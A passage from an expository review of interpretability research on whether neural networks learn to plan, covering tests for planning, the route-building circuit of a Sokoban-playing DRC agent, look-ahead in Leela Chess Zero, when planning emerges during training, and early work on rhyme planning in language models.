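1. Success on hard tasks rules out only simple heuristics. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Without its handwritten search, its network still had a rating of 3,055, above the best human players. The network might simulate moves internally, or its heuristics might approximate what a search would find.

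2. The agent may benefit from thinking steps. Experimenters show it the same observation several times and discard the actions it chooses. Garriga-Alonso, in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a short talk on work in progress, took the benefit in Sokoban as a sign of a procedure that improves the agent's actions step by step, since training had included no such pauses. But a recurrent network might also need time just to take in the whole board. Bush and colleagues used a sharper version. In their levels, the agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target, but this blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. If the agent has to work backwards from the far end, longer corridors should require more thinking steps, and they did. The test misses planners that are already fast enough, and a network without recurrence can't take it at all.

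3. A decodable plan shows that information about the future is present, with all the reservations above.

4. The decoded plan may improve with computation. Bush and colleagues read it after each of the 15 internal passes that five thinking steps allow. The board doesn't change during this time, so a fixed description of it wouldn't become more informative. However, the score measures how well the reading matches what the agent later does. A rising score could mean only that the network is settling on a course, good or bad, so the success rate has to rise too.

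5. Interventions that redirect behaviour show that the network uses the plan. They don't show where the plan came from, and an agent could follow a memorised route just as faithfully.

6. The strongest evidence comes from identified parts that generate proposals, predict their results and evaluate them. The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues comes closest, with weights that extend a route square by square and negative signals that cut it back at obstacles. Researchers can check such an account by altering a part and predicting the result. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 one.

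The strongest evidence of planning, finding clean parts that carry out the search, may be unavailable for some networks that do search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that such networks will skip steps, discard options using heuristics, and work with compressed descriptions such as "threat to the queen" rather than with individual pieces. It also predicts that a language model would use different internal machinery for chess and for Go, although one search algorithm could serve both. If so, failing to find clean parts would be only weak evidence against planning, even though finding them would be strong evidence for it.

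The post also makes predictions that could prove it wrong. One is that networks trained on small knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit) will not rediscover the standard step-by-step solutions.

### Testing for a model of the present surroundings

None of these six tests directly measures whether a plan depends on the agent's current surroundings. Researchers can test this by changing the surroundings after the plan has formed. Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, and in all five of their examples the agent formed a new route. The change in the plan for distant squares is more informative than a turn at the wall, which a reflex could also produce. When they removed walls to open a shortcut, the agent's plan changed to include it in three examples but not in two others, perhaps because the network treats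 some routes as finished.

The researchers also tested the network on boards without the agent, and it still formed routes from boxes to targets. This suggests that the network has a general procedure for building routes, because it had no moves of its own to predict. It also suggests that its model of the situation is limited, since there was no agent to push the boxes.

A second kind of test looks for options that the agent considered and rejected. Garriga-Alonso hypothesized that a planning network holds several candidate plans and an evaluation of how well each serves the goal, and that probes could find both. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to look for the value of each plan and did not find it. They also checked whether the agent needed more thinking steps on levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions, and found no such relationship.

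These failures are one reason for the study's low-confidence conclusion that the agent doesn't search. They leave room for doubt because the plan probes are trained on what agents do, which never includes the options they reject. If the network stored those options in a different format from its chosen plan, the probes would have no examples of that format to learn from.

### Three networks in the corridor

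The corridor with the locking door shows which tests separate which networks. In its first version, the agent has to go back from square 3 to the key on square 1 before it passes the door after square 4. In the second, that key is a trap and another lies on the way to the chest. Imagine three networks that have trained on both:

- The lookup table recognises the layout afresh at every step and outputs a stored move.
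- The repairer drafts one route, predicts where it leads, and changes it if it fails.
- The comparer predicts the results of several routes, keeps their scores, and takes the best.

| Test | Lookup table | Repairer | Comparer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves both familiar corridors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solves an unfamiliar corridor | Only by luck | Yes | Yes |
| Gains from thinking steps | No | If short of time | If short of time |
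| Future moves are decodable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decoded plan changes while the agent waits | No | If still planning | If still planning |
| An intervention redirects it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reroutes when its route stops working | Only if it has stored the new layout | Yes | Yes |
| Reroutes when a better route opens | Only if it has stored the new layout | No | If still comparing |
| Holds scores for rejected routes | No | No | Yes |

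Thinking steps help a planner only if it would otherwise act before it finishes planning. Suppose the repairer and the comparer each need three steps of computation and walk towards the chest in the meantime. Their second move takes them through the door before they finish, so three thinking steps beforehand would prevent the mistake. If they finish planning before their first move, thinking steps don't help, and this test can't distinguish either of them from the lookup table.

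The lookup table passes the probe test because it has to recognise the corridor, and from that a probe can read that the agent will visit square 1 in the first version and not in the second. It can even pass a simple intervention test without having a plan. If we change its activations to represent the second corridor while the agent stands in the first, we redirect the agent to the right, where it gets trapped.

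A better intervention would insert, only once, a route that belongs to neither corridor, such as a step left, a step back and then the walk to the key. The table has nowhere to store such a route, so if the agent follows it, that is evidence of a stored plan. If the agent doesn't follow it, we learn little, because a planner may also drop the route to avoid the two wasted steps, which lower its reward by 0.2. Two equally good routes would make a fairer test, and Taufeeque and colleagues were able to hold their agent to one plan in such cases.

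Changing the task partway through an attempt can distinguish the repairer from the comparer. Suppose the agent is on square 2, on its way to the key. If the key jumps to square 4, the old route fails and both planners turn round. If the first key stays where it is and a second appears on square 4, the old route needs seven more steps and turning round needs five. The repairer carries on because its route still works, while the comparer turns round if it is still comparing routes. The Sokoban agent that sometimes missed a new shortcut behaved like the repairer in those cases, though five examples are weak evidence.

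The clearest difference is that only the comparer holds scores for both routes, including the one it rejects. At the start of the first corridor, it holds a score of −2.0 for going right and 9.2 for going left. If an intervention raised the lower score above the higher one, the agent should walk into the trap. This test could miss a comparer that examines routes one at a time and remembers only the best so far, because it would look almost exactly like the repairer.

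The lookup table is also harder to rule out if it recognises the corridor once, at the start, and keeps the corridor's label in memory. The label then predicts every later move, and changing the label redirects the agent for the rest of the attempt. In these two corridors, the table would therefore satisfy the definition of a causally represented plan. Only testing the agent in an unfamiliar corridor or inspecting the table's parts would show that it is a lookup table.

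## What has been found inside agents that learned to plan?

Most of what researchers know about the internal workings of learned planning comes from one small network design trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box on the wrong target can block the way to the others, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable, although the player can keep moving until time runs out. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general.

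### A memory in the shape of the board

Guez and colleagues named their model-free agent DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. The version that later researchers examined has three layers. Each layer keeps a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board, which carries over from one move to the next. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, feeding the last layer's output back into the first, so it performs nine layer updates between receiving the board and choosing a move.

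Each layer uses information from only one square away in each direction, so detailed information about a distant wall takes several rounds to reach a box. The network also shares a summary of the whole board, which spreads faster but contains little about where things are. Extra time can therefore help the agent by letting detailed information travel farther.

Two groups have since trained their own copies. The copy that Bush and colleagues studied receives the board as symbols. Taufeeque and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, trained one that receives an image with one pixel per square and loses 0.1 reward per step instead of 0.01. The networks are independent of each other, but the groups aren't fully independent because Garriga-Alonso belongs to both.

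### Routes drawn in arrows

Bush and colleagues probed for the next push of a box off each square and for the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The summary *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* reports macro F1 scores above 0.8 for the agent's steps and above 0.86 for the pushes at every layer, while probes given only the raw board reached 0.2 and 0.25 respectively. Probes that also read the neighbouring squares did hardly any better. The network evidently stores its predictions about a square at that square, so the researchers could draw them as arrows on a picture of the board.

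The arrows mostly join into routes from particular boxes to particular targets, and they often form a complete solution very early in a level. Most of the mistakes are in how the agent walks between pushes. The researchers suspect that it plans routes for the boxes first and then fits its own movements around them.

The researchers tried to steer the agent onto the longer of two routes in 400 levels. In 200 of these, the agent had two routes to walk, and in the other 200, a box had two routes to follow. Alterations at the third layer produced the longer route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box levels. Alterations of similar size from random probes did so in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively.

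The comparison for walking is weaker because the random probes' results varied widely. The five probes averaged 27.8% success with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one must have succeeded in more than 60% of the levels. Apparently, crude disturbances can also make the agent take the longer route. For the boxes, random probes almost never worked at the third layer, and this result matters more because getting the boxes to their targets is the hard part of the game. At the first layer, the gap for boxes was much narrower, with 56.2% success for trained probes and 31.5% for random ones.

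### How a route forms

Bush and colleagues also watched the arrows appear from one internal pass to the next. Some routes grew from a box towards a target, while others grew backwards from a target until they reached a box or a half-finished route coming the other way. Several routes could grow in the same pass, whereas standard planning programs extend one position at a time. Growing a route from both ends is efficient because each half has less distance to cover.

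The agent also revised routes that had problems. In one level, it first planned to push a box along the shortest route to a target, through a corridor. That push would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box, and over the next few passes a longer route replaced it. The planned routes also changed to avoid walls that the researchers added partway through a level. The agent could form routes for five or six boxes although it had trained with only four. On boards with no agent present, the network sometimes formed routes and then lost them many steps later, which the researchers could not explain.

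All of these are hand-designed examples, usually five of each kind. The corridor test, in which a tempting first push seals off another box, comes closer to a measurement. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. (One sentence of the paper gives the second length as 4, but its description of the levels gives 6, which also fits the even spacing.) Each thinking step contains three internal passes, so the agent needed about three more passes for every four extra squares. This is roughly what one would expect if a route grew by a square or so per pass, though counting in whole thinking steps makes the estimate coarse.

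The decoded plans fit this reading. In five levels with 14-square corridors, the agent initially planned the fatal push. During the thinking steps, a path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and once it reached the entrance, the agent changed its plan for the nearby box. The agent solved all five levels with thinking steps and none without them.

### Harder levels, and an agent that stalls

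In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their probes on the hardest levels from a standard collection graded by difficulty, which greedy play can't solve. Their probe for box movements predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance, while the median solution of an ordinary training level takes only 30 steps. They left out the first five steps of each attempt, when the plan was still forming.

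When the researchers altered the planned direction of a box at a single square, the agent pushed the box in the new direction in 49.3% of cases on average. Many of the failures made sense. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if it later had to get the box away from that wall. So the researchers also tried all three alternative directions at each point and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end, which raised the figure to 82.5%. When they stopped imposing a bad plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it.

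The average is lower than the 80.6% that Bush and colleagues reached for boxes, but the two tests differ in difficulty. Their levels always contained a second route that worked, and they altered squares along the whole short route at every step. In a hard level, most changes of direction ruin the solution. Resisting such changes is some evidence that an agent keeps checking its plan against the board, which a network replaying a stored route would not do.

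Six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%, but with more than 16 the rate declined slightly. (The group's 2025 paper reports the same figure for ten repeats of the first observation.) The benefit came largely from levels in which the agent would otherwise have acted too early. In levels that it solved with six thinking steps but failed without any, the agent without thinking steps pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too soon.

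The trained agent also sometimes gives itself extra time by walking in a circle, without touching a box, before it starts pushing. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a four-step circle reduces it by 0.4, while finishing the level adds 10. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, the circle increases the expected reward when it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points.

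The researchers collected 13,702 of these circles and tested in several ways whether the agent used them to plan. Half of the circles begin within the first four steps of a level, according to *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) found that in the hard levels, the agent's plan was worse at the start of a circle (an F1 score of 51%) than at the same moment in other attempts (68%). It then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers inserted a thinking pause just before a circle would have begun, lasting as long as the circle, 82.39% of circles disappeared, the 2024 study reports.

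They also retrained the network with an extra action that did nothing and carried a smaller penalty than a move. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agent stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time it spent on both stayed about the same.

This is good evidence that the circles give the network time to plan, but weaker evidence that the network detects when its plan is unfinished. A half-formed plan might simply be too weak to trigger a push, and training could have kept that arrangement because it happened to improve performance.

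### Is it search?

Both groups found a plan that predicted the agent's behaviour, improved with more computation and changed the agent's actions when altered, but they disagreed about what produces it. Bush and colleagues described the agent's planning procedure as resembling parallelised bidirectional search. Taufeeque and colleagues had held in 2024, with low confidence, that the agent does not search.

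The two groups disagree partly about what counts as planning. For the Cambridge-led group around Bush, an agent was planning if it extended routes step by step and dropped the ones that failed. The FAR.AI group wanted to see it compare competing plans. They also saw the agent revise its plans. In one level, the probe first showed the fourth box going down and to the right, and later the agent took it another way. But they never saw two plans at the same time.

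The probes were poorly suited to finding competing routes. If two candidate routes leave a square in different directions, a probe that outputs only one direction per square will show only the stronger route. Researchers needed a way to examine each direction separately.

### The circuit

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected the network's memory directly, without probes. The memory has three layers with 32 numbers per square, which makes 96 channels, each a map of the board. Many channels represent a direction of movement. If a channel for "right" has a high value at some square, a box on that square will go right. The researchers sorted all 96 channels into groups by hand and, for several groups, measured how often altering the channels changed the agent's next action as intended.

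| Group of channels | Number | What it holds | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Directions in which boxes will leave each square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Directions in which the agent will leave each square | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Mixtures of two or more directions | Not given |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move | 98.9% |
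| Next action, spread over the board | 4 | The same, ready for output | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | Not given |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern | Not given |

The near-perfect scores belong to channels just before the output, where control over the next move is unsurprising. The box-movement channels matter more for planning, and they improve only slightly on the old probe's 82.5%. The larger gain is that the researchers could now trace the plan back to the weights that produce it.

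The process begins with weights that respond to objects on the board by placing short stretches of route beside boxes and targets, pointing away from the boxes and towards the targets. A second set of weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthens these stretches. When the value for "right" is high at one square, one of these kernels raises it at the next square along, and another extends the route backward in the same way. Others turn corners by passing activation from one direction to another, such as from "right" to "down". The straight-line weights are larger than the turning ones, which biases the agent towards going straight until something stops it.

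Walls, targets and other boxes stop a route by adding negative values to the channels. The extension weights carry these values along the route, as they do positive ones. A route that runs into a wall therefore disappears from its far end back towards its start, and an alternative can replace it. In the ICLR slides, Taufeeque and colleagues report that removing the negative values made the agent ignore the wall.

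If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until one remains. A small lead is enough to decide which, as a simplified rule with invented weights shows. On every pass, the rule doubles each direction's value, subtracts the other's, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If "down" starts at 0.55 and "right" at 0.50, they become 0.60 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.30, and then 1 and 0.

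Taufeeque and colleagues built a level to observe this, in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were visible in the channels at the start. Within two steps, the route that began with "down" had become dominant, partly because the weights slightly favour that direction. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

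The suppression applies only to short-term channels, which hold moves for roughly the next ten steps. Long-term channels hold later moves. Suppose one box must cross a square going right and a second box must later cross the same square going down. The network keeps the second move in a long-term channel until the first has happened, then transfers it to a short-term one. Without something like this, the two plans would cancel each other out.

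### How much the circuit settles

The level with two routes shows that the agent can hold rival plans at the same time and has an identifiable mechanism for choosing between them, which resolves one point of the dispute. The 2025 paper therefore describes the process as bidirectional search, as Bush and colleagues had. Garriga-Alonso's original guess, that a planning network would contain candidate plans with evaluations attached, also looks more plausible than it did in 2024.

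It is less clear whether the agent evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the values in the path channels to a Q function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. In their slides, they call it "sort of a value function". As in a Q function, targets raise the values, obstacles lower them, both effects travel along a route, and the stronger direction wins. But a proper Q function would rate a long route below a short one, because every step reduces the reward, and these values don't depend on a route's length. The agent still tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress competing routes. Using this knowledge, the researchers got the agent to take the longer of two paths.

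So the selection works more like a race than a comparison of scores. That would explain why the 2024 value probe found nothing, since the network may never compute a value for a whole plan. A race would also take time in proportion to the length of the routes, not the number of positions A* has to examine. This fits Taufeeque and colleagues' earlier finding that levels needing more thinking steps had longer solutions.

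The agent's knowledge of the game is similarly partial. The extension weights encode that a box pushed right moves one square right, and the negative values mark impossible moves. The 2025 paper calls this part of a transition model. The researchers have not found a place where the network represents the complete board as it would look after several pushes.

They nevertheless present the agent as a concrete example of an inner optimiser, and say that it answers the question of whether such agents exist. They also note that its internal values leave out the cost of each step, and so differ harmlessly from the training reward. Whether the claim holds depends on how strictly one reads the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, which requires the system to represent the objective of its search internally. The DRC agent clearly searches for routes that connect boxes to targets, but its objective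 seems to consist of where routes start, where they stop and which of them connect first. No separate part of the network grades a finished plan, and the agent's planning loop mostly takes the first workable plan rather than the best one.

The detailed analysis covers one trained network, and 21 of its 96 channels remain unexplained. The researchers applied a simpler automatic labelling method to four more networks they had trained separately, and found the same kinds of extension weights and the same suppression between directions.

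### Chess and other networks

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found signs of looking ahead in a much stronger player, the neural network of the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero. They examined the network without the handwritten search that normally accompanies it. In positions where the network's output favored a single line, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Activations at the squares of certain future moves also had an unusually strong effect on the network's current move.

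Leela's network passes each position through a fixed stack of layers and has no memory to revise. The result therefore shows that a network can look a short way ahead without the repeated computation the DRC agent relies on, but it doesn't show a planning loop. As Bush and colleagues point out, the chess study did not investigate a wider capacity to plan, and the network could be predicting a reply two turns away by recognising a familiar tactical pattern.

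Follow-up work tests how much the Sokoban results depend on the DRC design. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a version with one layer and nine passes per move, and in one with nine layers and a single pass. They applied the same method to a ResNet, a standard image-recognition design with no recurrent memory, and their slides report preliminary evidence that it builds its plan from layer to layer. Taufeeque and colleagues also report a plan that affects behaviour in a ResNet, but only one of their main findings held there, while most held in a smaller DRC network with one layer and one pass.

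The form of planning seems to depend on the game. In Mini PacMan, a simplified maze game, Bush and colleagues found signs that a DRC agent plans only forwards, over a distance that varies with the situation. That makes sense if training finds whatever procedure suits the task. In Sokoban, every route begins at a box and ends at a target, and few other environments make it so obvious where a backward search should start.

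### Small networks in tidy worlds

The FAR.AI agent has about 1.29 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as the 2019 language model GPT-2 small, yet it took several papers to explain even part of how it plans. The researchers could read its plans so easily because its memory has the same layout as the board. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* attributes the agent's implicit model of its surroundings largely to this match, which the designers built in when they chose the architecture. A network whose memory matched the board less closely might plan just as well but be much harder to read, or it might never learn to plan from reward alone.

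The learned procedure also has limits. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage so that it could play on larger boards, then tested it on simple zigzag levels with one long route. It solved all of them up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it received, whereas a conventional search program would solve them given enough time. Strengthening the extension weights later got the network through one much larger level, which suggests that long routes had been fading before they could connect.

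In Sokoban, the agent can see the whole board, each action has one certain result, and a push affects only neighbouring squares. An agent in a building with closed doors would first have to work out what lies behind them and keep track of several possibilities, and none of the circuits found so far does anything like that. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

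## When in training did planning appear in these agents?

The circuits and decoded routes described so far belong to networks that had finished training. Finding out when they formed requires repeating the measurements on earlier checkpoints, which both Sokoban groups partly did. Bush and colleagues looked closely at the first fifth of a fairly short training run, while Taufeeque and colleagues followed the planning effect through a run eight times as long.

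### Fifty checkpoints

Bush and colleagues trained their network on 250 million transitions and saved a checkpoint every million for the first 50 million. At each checkpoint they trained new probes to predict the agent's future steps and box pushes. They couldn't reuse earlier probes because the agent's behavior changes as it learns. The agent played 1,000 episodes at each checkpoint to train the probes and 500 more to test them.

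They took three measurements at each checkpoint:

1. The macro F1 score of the probes, which measures how well the network represents its plan.
2. The improvement of the plan during five thinking steps, F(15) − F(1), where F(n) is the probes' score after the nth internal pass.
3. The number of levels, out of 1,000 of medium difficulty, that the agent solved with five thinking steps but not without them.

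The plan representations and the ability to refine a plan while standing still largely emerged early in training. Checkpoints with better plan representations solved more additional levels when given thinking steps, and this held for all three layers. The number of additional levels solved also correlated with how much the plan improved during thinking.

After 50 million transitions, the probes still scored somewhat lower than on the finished network. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations keep improving slightly throughout training. Part of the gap might arise because the finished network's probes were trained on three times as many episodes. But 1,000 episodes should be enough to train a probe with 160 weights, so their interpretation seems reasonable.

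### A step or a slope?

These results show when planning rose during training, but not whether it rose gradually or suddenly. Bush and colleagues call the rise early, but they don't say how many transitions it took or test whether a sudden jump would describe it better than a steady climb. Their charts relating the plan to the benefit of thinking show each checkpoint as a point, with no axis for training time, so a slow rise and a fast one could produce points along the same line.

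Probe scores can also rise because an agent's play becomes more consistent, which makes it easier to predict whether or not the agent is planning. At the start of training the agent acts almost at random, so no probe could predict its moves well, whatever the network represented. Probes on the raw board would show how much of the rise comes from this, but the paper describes that comparison only for trained agents. The second measurement, the difference between F(1) and F(15), is better evidence of a process that improves the plan, because both come from the same checkpoint and predict the same behaviour.

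A checkpoint study can also miss a plan if its probes test for the wrong thing. In Mini PacMan, Bush and colleagues first probed for the agent's movements over the rest of the episode, as they had in Sokoban, and found little. They got better results with probes limited to the next 16 steps. If they had used only the first kind of probe to follow that agent through training, they might have concluded that planning never began.

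Plans might also lengthen gradually. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a smaller network with one layer and one pass per move. Probes trained on this network predicted box movements well in the short term but less well further ahead. A larger network might go through a similar stage early in training. An average score over all squares wouldn't distinguish a short, reliable plan from a long, unreliable one.

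### What rising together cannot show

A correlation across checkpoints is little evidence of which developed first, the plan representation or the benefit from thinking steps. Suppose, for example, that the representation grows steadily from nothing to full strength over the first 10 million transitions, and the benefit does the same between 5 and 15 million. Across 50 checkpoints, the correlation between them would be about 0.90, even though the benefit lags by five million transitions. The correlation would be the same if the benefit came first.

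Bush and colleagues make a slightly stronger claim: the agent reliably benefits from thinking only once its plan representations are sufficiently formed. Their charts could have contradicted this, for instance if checkpoints with poor representations had gained many levels from thinking. But almost everything about a network improves early in training, including its recognition of walls and its estimate of future reward. These abilities would probably also rise with the benefit from thinking, whether or not they contributed to it.

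The third measurement has its own weakness. As the appendix describes it, the measurement counts levels that the agent failed by default and solved after thinking, but doesn't subtract levels that it solved by default and failed after thinking. Five extra steps change the contents of the network's memory, which could by chance turn some failures into successes and some successes into failures. If 30 levels changed from failure to success and 25 from success to failure, the count would be 30, but the net gain would be 5.

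The evidence that plans cause the agent's behavior is better in the finished network. Bush and colleagues built 200 more levels in which a tempting first push seals off a corridor. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps, and the vast majority with enough thinking steps. The researchers then withheld the extra time and added part of the missing plan to the activations. In one version, they marked the direction in which the agent should step into the corridor, which it would otherwise have worked out by planning backwards from the far end. This was highly successful at the second layer. In another, they marked the direction in which to push the box out of the way. This did no better than random changes at the second layer but worked much better at the third.

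So in the finished network, part of a plan can substitute for thinking time. Repeating the experiment at early checkpoints would show when this became possible. None of the four training-time analyses in the paper's appendix includes such an intervention, so it is unknown when the plan began to control the agent's behaviour.

Two of the group's other networks show that the benefit from extra thinking steps is a poor gauge of whether a plan exists. Both trained for 100 million transitions under the same scheme. The network with nine layers and one pass per move solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and five thinking steps let it solve another 5.3% of medium levels. The network with one layer and nine passes per move solved 84.9%, and thinking steps added only 0.8%. Probes could read a plan in both networks, and altering the plan changed what they did. An agent that already runs its layer nine times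 before every move may gain little from more passes, so dating planning by this benefit alone could easily have missed it in the one-layer network.

### A longer run, and an effect that shrinks

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network for 2.003 billion steps and measured the planning effect as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of the effect appeared within the first 70 million steps, and they describe the rise as steep. The effect grew a little more until about 200 million steps. After that it levelled off on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. (An earlier version of the paper described the effect on hard levels as still increasing, so any late growth there is probably slight.)

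The effect didn't level off because learning had stopped. At 200 million steps the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was still about 90% of its starting value, and the network went on improving for a long time:

| Training steps | DRC, ordinary levels | DRC, medium levels | ResNet, medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
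| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

The simplest explanation for the decline on medium levels is that fewer failures were left to rescue. If s is the success rate without thinking steps, r the share of failures that thinking turns into successes, and l the share of successes that it spoils, then

planning effect = (1 − s) · r − s · l

Suppose r stays at 12% and l at 1% throughout training. With the success rates in the table, the planning effect on medium levels falls from 5.8 percentage points at 100 million steps to 2.0 at 2 billion, even though thinking rescues the same share of failures. More failures should remain to be rescued in the hard set, because Guez and colleagues built it from levels that better-trained networks couldn't solve. The number of failures left to rescue could therefore explain both curves. It almost certainly contributes,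 but r probably changes too, because the medium levels still unsolved late in training are likely to be the hardest ones.

Amortisation is another possibility. Taufeeque and colleagues suggested at first that the network had learned better heuristics for medium levels. These heuristics might choose the agent's moves directly, so that the plan no longer mattered, or they might help the network draft a better plan on the first pass, which would then guide the agent as before. The interventions on planned box movements support the second version, because they often redirected the finished agent on medium levels. The plan therefore still strongly influenced the agent on the kind of level where the benefit from thinking had declined.

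Training may also have made the planning loop faster. If the weights that extend a route grow stronger, the route can reach its target in fewer passes, and the agent needs less extra time. The agent's behaviour would then look much like amortisation, although the network would still be planning by the same method.

The later version of the paper suggests instead that the planning effect may shrink because the network gets better at judging when to think. The finished agent sometimes walks in circles to gain time to think. An agent that did this exactly when it needed to would gain little from forced thinking steps, even if it planned more than it had earlier in training. Counting the circles at each checkpoint would be a straightforward test, since if this explanation is right, they should become more frequent or better timed as the planning effect shrinks.

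The shrinking effect would mean that the network had come to rely less on planning only if heuristics bypassed the plan. Under the other explanations, the planning loop could matter as much at the end of training as it did at 200 million steps.

### Early is not the same as abrupt

Both groups found that planning came early, but their time scales are hard to compare.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
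|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 250 million | 2,003 million |
| Experience per update | 320 transitions | 5,120 transitions |
| Thinking steps in the test | 5 | 8 |
| Planning largely present | Within the first 50 million | Within the first 70 million |
| Share of training | 20% | 3.5% |
| Updates by then | About 156,000 | About 13,700 |

The last row assumes one update per batch in the first study and one per round of data collection in the second. The two results look similar when counted in transitions, but the first study's period contains more than eleven times as many updates. Both figures are upper limits, since planning could have formed well before either period ended.

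"Early" describes when in training the onset happens, and "abrupt" describes how long it lasts. In Bush and colleagues' training run, an ability that grew a little with every update over the first 50 million transitions, a fifth of training, would be early but gradual. An ability that appeared between two neighbouring checkpoints at 200 million transitions would be late and abrupt.

By the definition used so far, an onset is abrupt if it is short compared with the whole of training, so the label depends on when training stops. The onset in the longer run was fairly abrupt, because most of it fits into 3.5% of training. But if Taufeeque and colleagues had stopped after 100 million steps, the same onset could have taken up as much as 70% of training, and we would call it gradual even though the network itself would have been no different.

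Planning arrived while the network was learning most of what it needed for ordinary levels. At 100 million steps, it already solved 95.4% of them, compared with 99.3% at the end of training. This is some evidence against a version of Ruthenis's story in which a network first masters the game with heuristics and starts planning much later. It doesn't contradict the order of his milestones, because the network could have gone through all of them in the first 70 million steps.

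The steepness that Taufeeque and colleagues describe is the best sign so far of a fairly quick onset, but it concerns behaviour, which could change quickly while the mechanism grew slowly. The evidence from their smaller network is weaker. Its learning curve, unlike the main network's, did not match the one Guez and colleagues published. In discussing the mismatch, Taufeeque and colleagues report reduced stability, with pronounced oscillations during training. They also calculated the smaller network's planning effect by subtracting the success rate without thinking from the best rate with any number of thinking steps. If these rates fluctuate randomly, the best of several will usually be higher than a single one, even if thinking doesn't help.

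### Other agents

In October 2026, Du and Chung (2026) revisited Bush and colleagues' question in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave teams of AI agents a Sokoban environment and one trained network, and asked whether such a network forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. The teams had no access to the original findings or the web. Over three runs, they recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings listed in advance. They did better with probes than with interventions, and missed that the network plans in both directions. This lends some independent support to the results on finished networks, although Chung was also an author of the original paper. The teams couldn't test when planning had emerged because they had only one checkpoint.

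*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* studies foraging agents in a less tidy world than Sokoban, with scattered patches of food, predators and large arenas. It reports structured, planning-like behaviour in model-free recurrent agents that have no explicit memory module or world model. The agents' record of their own position becomes more accurate, but this is only one part of what planning would need. Finding when planning appeared would require probing for the agent's future route, and intervening on that route, at successive checkpoints.

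For most of the other agents that show signs of planning, the evidence comes from finished networks. These include Leela Chess Zero's chess network, and the Mini PacMan agent and ResNet that Bush and colleagues examined. We know roughly what these networks can do at the end of training, but not when they became able to do it.

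## How does planning grow in language models?

Researchers mostly study language models after training too, so the problem of timing remains. But developers often release a model in several sizes, from under a billion weights to tens of billions, and researchers have compared these sizes much as Bush and colleagues compared checkpoints. There is now fairly detailed evidence on how planning grows with a model's size, but much less on how it grows during training. A model with 14 billion weights doesn't become the finished 4-billion-weight model at some point in its training, so comparing the two can't show whether the larger one began to plan early or late, or suddenly or slowly.

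A plan that a model holds in its activations is different from one that it writes out. Many models now write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary text, before they answer. In it, a model can propose a step, work out what follows and retract it. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so the text serves as a memory, and even a network with a fixed number of layers can run a planning loop for as long as it keeps writing. A plan in the activations is much harder to find than a written one, which anyone can read, and most of the research on plans in activations uses rhyming poems.

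### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets. The researchers gave it a first line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought.

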